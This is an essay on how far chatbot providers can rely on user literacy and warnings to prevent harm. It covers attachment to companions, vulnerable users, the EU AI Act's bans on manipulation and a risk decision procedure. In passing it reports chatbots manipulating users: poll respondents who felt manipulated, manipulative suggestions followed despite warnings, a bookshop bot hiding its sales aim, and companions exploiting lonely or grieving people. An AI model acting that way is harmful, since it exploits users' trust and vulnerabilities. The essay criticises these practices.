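*I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 essay from 4TU.Ethics, argues that AI literacy is necessary but will not protect people from harmful attachment to chatbots. It says the problem is often what people want, and knowledge doesn't remove a desire for company or approval. The essay gives the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had seen him spend months building ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. Although she understood that ELIZA was just software, she had typed only a few messages to it before requesting that he step outside.

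The secretary's request is weak evidence of this, since someone writing a diary may also want to be alone. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* describes a more striking case, that of the biologist Richard Dawkins, who follows the philosophical literature on consciousness but came to see the chatbot Claude as a conscious friend after hours of conversation. Dawkins appears to have changed his mind about what Claude was, so this is not quite an example of someone knowing one thing and feeling another. It does suggest that expertise does not always prevent attachment.

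The studies of people who became attached to companions they knew were machines, and a May 2026 poll of American chatbot users, support the essay better than either story does. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the users polled said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. They had noticed the habit, but apparently that had not been enough to stop it. The poll also found that 22 per cent of users, possibly including some of the same people, said they had felt manipulated. This figure leaves out any manipulation that users did not notice.

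The argument from desire is less convincing for ordinary mistakes. The lawyers in the Lacey case had no emotional attachment to the false citations, and a quick search would have exposed the invented ones. Knowledge and a habit of checking can help more with false citations than with loneliness.

A second objection is that measures aimed at individuals draw attention and support away from changes to the system, such as regulation and taxes. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) is by two behavioural scientists who once favoured such measures and now consider that approach a mistake. They found the results "disappointingly modest", but their greater concern is the loss of support for changes to the system. They also argue that corporate opponents of such changes have long encouraged the focus on individuals. Their main examples are climate change, obesity, retirement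 savings and plastic waste.

Other behavioural researchers dispute this history and say they meant to add to regulation, not replace it. The examples also don't show that AI literacy courses have delayed any AI regulation. But an assessor can look for the same effect inside a company by asking which design changes it considered for a hazard and why it rejected them. If the company answers that users already get a warning, the service may be less safe than it would have been without the warning.

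Finally, protection that relies on users is hardest on people with less time and attention to spare, such as those who read slowly, work two jobs or are using a second language. A provider can fix a fault once, while every user has to stay alert in every conversation, often with several services. As the calculation with two groups showed, a measure can also lower the total number of harms without helping the weaker group at all.

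### What users can still contribute

Some risks depend on facts that only the user knows. The Johner Institute's *risk minimization* gives the example of medical software that shows a pop-up warning when two prescribed medicines reinforce each other's effects. The doctor may want that combined effect, or may know that the patient has taken both safely for years. Blocking every such prescription would prevent some harm but also cause some. The Johner Institute stresses that manufacturers may use information as a safety measure, as long as they try the better options first.

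Even when some protection is left to users, the provider can make their part easier. If someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, the chatbot could ask about kidney disease and other medicines before answering. This is better than ending the answer with a reminder to consider personal circumstances, because the user may not know which circumstances matter.

Warnings can also have measurable effects, as the experiments on political persuasion and trip planning showed, and that is enough to justify adding a tested warning to other protections. But people who saw AI Watchdog's dismissible warnings still followed more than half of the manipulative suggestions, so such a warning would be a poor substitute for a chatbot that doesn't manipulate them.

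The most difficult objection to heavy protection is that it can override adults' choices. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* accepts that some people choose a chatbot over a human therapist and may end up less anxious or depressed. Its author objects that this separates one desire, such as relief from anxiety, from a much richer human relationship. That may be a loss, but someone who cannot afford a therapist, or has tried one and hated it, may reasonably prefer the relief. A provider that removed all warmth from its companion chatbot would make that decision for them.

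A good compromise is to make the safer setting the default and let adults change it. For example, an AI companion could start without romantic role-play or long-term memory, and an adult could turn either on. The provider shouldn't keep asking people to turn them on, or the default will soon protect only people who can keep refusing. It also shouldn't offer a setting that turns off the companion's response to a suicidal user, because someone who chose that setting while feeling well might badly need the response a month later.

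### Children, older people and people in distress

Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but nearly half of the American 9- to 12-year-olds in a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media had used an AI chatbot or companion (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). A provider therefore can't assume that an age limit in its terms keeps children out.

Machinery manufacturers must plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", use that goes against the instructions but follows from predictable human behaviour. The European Commission's examples include carelessness, taking the easiest route through a task, and the behaviour of children. By this standard, a 12-year-old on a popular chatbot is a foreseeable user, and so is an employee who accepts an answer because a deadline is near.

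*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong friendship, so it would be a mistake to design protection only for people with no friends.

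People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

According to NPR, a survey of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that those who used AI when they were in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Here too, the cause is unclear. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the survey, says preliminary data from other research suggest the link may go both ways.

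There is good evidence that distressed young people use chatbots, but much weaker evidence that chatbots worsen their distress. The first finding is enough for a provider to act on when designing its service, because a service whose users include people with a history of suicidal thoughts has to respond safely to them whether or not it contributed to their distress. The question of cause matters more for deciding whether to discourage young people from using companions at all, since doing so could also remove a source of comfort.

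Older people account for a large share of the AI-labelled fraud losses reported to the FBI, but that may be because they have more savings to lose, not because they are easier to fool. They are less lonely on average than the young. International Business Times' *Young Americans Are Twice As Likely To Feel Lonely As Seniors* (2026) reports a survey in which 48 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 experienced loneliness, compared with 24 per cent of those aged 60 and over. A companion service that gave extra protection only to pensioners would miss most of its lonely users.

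Vulnerability can also change quickly. A confident 40-year-old may be easy to exploit in the week after a divorce or a cancer diagnosis, and nothing in their account settings will show it. The provider could look for signs of distress in the conversation, but this would intrude on users' privacy and still miss people who hide how they feel. For severe hazards, protecting everyone by default is better than depending on finding the vulnerable users in time.

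### What the AI Act forbids outright

The EU bans some ways of using AI to influence people, no matter how well prepared the user is. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists nine banned practices. Two of them, harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, have been illegal since February 2025.

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

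Neither ban has an exception for users who read a warning, took a course or ticked a consent box. This makes sense because users' consent means little when the system undermines the judgment they use to give it. The fact that one alert user sees through a deceptive loan chatbot does not make the chatbot lawful if it is reasonably likely to cause others significant harm.

Complying with the bans is only a minimum, because they require significant harm and so leave out a lot of bad behaviour. They probably wouldn't cover the bookshop chatbot that concealed its sales aim, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others. Loneliness and grief are not on the second ban's list of vulnerabilities, so an AI companion that exploited a bereaved adult might escape it. The first ban could still apply if the companion used manipulative techniques and the harm was serious enough.

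In December 2026, a further ban takes effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It protects affected people who may never have used the system, so users' skill could not replace it.

### A decision procedure

Once a provider has checked that a practice is legal, it can decide how much protection to leave to users by considering five things about each hazard.

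The provider should work out the worst harm that could plausibly happen to one person if the user does nothing. If that harm is death, serious injury or financial ruin, a measure that depends on the user should never be the only protection.

Users can do more of the checking when their mistakes are reversible. Ordering the wrong item is only a nuisance if the shop will take it back, but a leaked medical record can't be made private again. The provider should count a harm as reversible only if it has tested the refund process or undo button with real users.

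It helps to describe the weakest foreseeable user as a specific person, such as a 14-year-old alone at one in the morning or a new employee working in a second language. A company can identify foreseeable users from its logs, complaints and advertising. For example, a company that markets an AI companion to lonely people should expect lonely users.

Evidence that a measure such as a warning protects users should come from people like them and should show what those people did, not whether they liked the warning. If there is no such evidence, the provider should assume that the measure prevents no harm when estimating residual risk. If the measure has been tested, the provider should use the lower end of the plausible range for how much harm it prevents.

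**Cheaper alternatives.** A provider should compare the cost of a measure that relies on users with the cost of what it could do itself, and should include the value of users' time. Suppose a companion service has a million users (the figures are invented). It can show them all a warning that takes five seconds to read, or spend £20,000 on removing its "I miss you" notifications. The warning costs the provider almost nothing, but reading it takes users about 1,389 hours in total. At £15 an hour, that is about £20,800, already more than the redesign, and the cost recurs every time the warning appears.

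The procedure gives different answers for different hazards:

| Hypothetical hazard | Worst plausible harm | Weakest foreseeable user | What the provider can do | What to leave to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writing tool suggests a clumsy phrase | Minor embarrassment | Someone writing in a second language | Show the change clearly | The final decision |
| A shopping agent buys from a dishonest seller | Loss of a month's spare money | Someone who won't see the alert until evening | Use only sellers with guaranteed refunds | The choice of product and the spending limit |
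| A companion gives a suicidal user a harmful reply | Death | A teenager alone at night | Test and fix its crisis replies, and offer human help | Nothing that the user's safety depends on |

Sometimes the harm is severe, nobody has shown that the warning works, and the provider can't find an affordable way to make the service safer. According to BSI, when a medical device manufacturer is in this position and further risk control isn't practicable, ISO 14971 allows it to weigh the device's benefits against the remaining risk. If the benefits aren't great enough, the manufacturer must modify the device, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients), or abandon it.

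A chatbot provider should accept the same choices. If it restricts the service to adults, it needs an age check that works, because 12-year-olds already use chatbots despite the age limits in the terms. If it cannot keep out the people the service is likely to harm badly, it should not launch.
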